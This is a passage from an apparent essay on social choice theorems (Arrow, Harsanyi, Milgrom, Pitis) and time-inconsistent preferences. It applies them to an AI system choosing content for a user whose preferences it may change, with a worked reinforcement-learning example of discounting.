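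"Dictator" has a weaker meaning here than in Arrow's original theorem because, as Milgrom points out, a different party may get its favourite policy if the parties' preferences change. He also explains that an efficient policy can't simply favour the impatient party early and the patient party later, because any state can follow any other, so the state can't record the date. If it could, the policy could gradually shift from favouring one party to favouring the other.

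In a human life, the state includes the date, because a forty-year-old cannot become thirty again and an assistant has a clock. Arrow wanted the date to be irrelevant to environmental policy, but an assistant has no similar reason to ignore its user's age. A finite life also ends before the weights reach their limit, and after 20 periods the impatient party still has about 9% of the total. Natural Bob and influenced Bob disagree about conspiracy content, not about how long to wait for it, since both count every step equally in the examples. Milgrom notes that parties with the same discount factor can share control of an efficient policy.

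Hayashi and colleagues survey other ways economists have found around these results. One of them, by Feng and Ke, counts each person's successive selves as separate people, so the planner has to follow a unanimous preference only if all of those selves share it. The planner no longer has to adopt one person's preferences, but must be more patient than every individual. Counting more selves makes a compromise possible here because unanimous agreement becomes rarer and so restricts the planner less.

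### Rewards that depend on the past

Pitis shows how the same difficulty arises in reinforcement learning, using the example of an agent that chooses every day between work and play. Play is worth 0.5 on the day and has a discount factor of 0.5, while work is worth 0.3 and has a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two values.

| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
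| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The agent plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. Tomorrow it faces the same four totals, so it plays again. It never starts work, which is the worst of the four plans.

Pitis proves that this problem is general. Suppose the overall preference satisfies the conditions of Harsanyi's theorem, and today's preferences about tomorrow's choices always match tomorrow's preferences. Harsanyi's theorem gives each objective a fixed weight. For two objectives with discount factors γ<sub>1</sub> and γ<sub>2</sub>, the consistency condition then requires

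$$w_1\gamma_1=w_1\gamma_\Sigma \qquad\text{and}\qquad w_2\gamma_2=w_2\gamma_\Sigma$$

where γ<sub>Σ</sub> is the overall discount factor. If neither weight is zero, both objectives must have the same discount factor, so no consistent combination exists when they differ.

The proof assumes that the reward for an action depends only on the present state. Pitis proposes letting it depend on the past as well, which requires storing one extra number per objective. If the agent in the example remembers on the second day that one day has passed, and keeps to the values it used on the first, a day of play is worth only 0.25. Playing once more and then working is then worth 2.68, while working from now on is worth 2.70, so the agent starts work as planned.

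The drawback of keeping to the plan is that, on the second day, the agent would again prefer to play if it recalculated from scratch. The memory holds it to the previous day's standpoint, so for a person's selves this remedy would be a mild form of initial reward. Pitis also proposes historical discounting, which gives up some consistency over time to treat later generations more fairly. A designer who cared more about fairness between selves than about consistency could make the same trade.

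### A list of voters that the system can change

The table lists the assumptions most doubtful for one person with a finite life. It includes Harsanyi's theorem even though that theorem does not rule out impartial rules.

| Theorem | Doubtful assumption |
|---|---|
| Arrow | The rule may not use the strength of anyone's preferences. |
| Harsanyi | All the selves use the same probabilities. |
| Greaves and Lederman | The order of two options may not depend on how anyone ranks a third. |
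| Ferejohn and Page; Packel | Time is endless, and the first self still judges after its own time has gone. |
| Bossert and Suzumura | Time is endless, and each self cares only about its own time. |
| Jackson and Yariv | The selves differ in patience, and postponing two plans equally must not change their order. |
| Milgrom | The future is endless, and the policy cannot take account of the date. |
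| Pitis | The objectives differ in patience, and rewards cannot depend on the past. |

A doubtful assumption means only that the proof may not apply. It doesn't show that a good rule exists.

All these theorems also assume that the parties and their preferences are fixed before anyone chooses between the options. In Bob's case, the system's choice helps determine which selves will exist. If only selves who actually exist get a vote, even weak Pareto is ambiguous, because "every self" could mean every self in a life without the content or every self in a life with it.

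A designer can fix the list of voters by giving a vote to every self the person could become, as ParetoUD does. The theorems can then apply, but the list depends on what the system can do. Suppose Bob could become any of three selves, whose favourite numbers of conspiracy items per day are 0, 2 and 10. If each self likes a number less the further it is from its favourite, 2 wins a majority vote among them. Then the company releases a more persuasive version of the feed, which could also turn Bob into either of two new selves who want 10 items a day. The median favourite is now 10, so 10 wins the vote before the new version has shown Bob anything.
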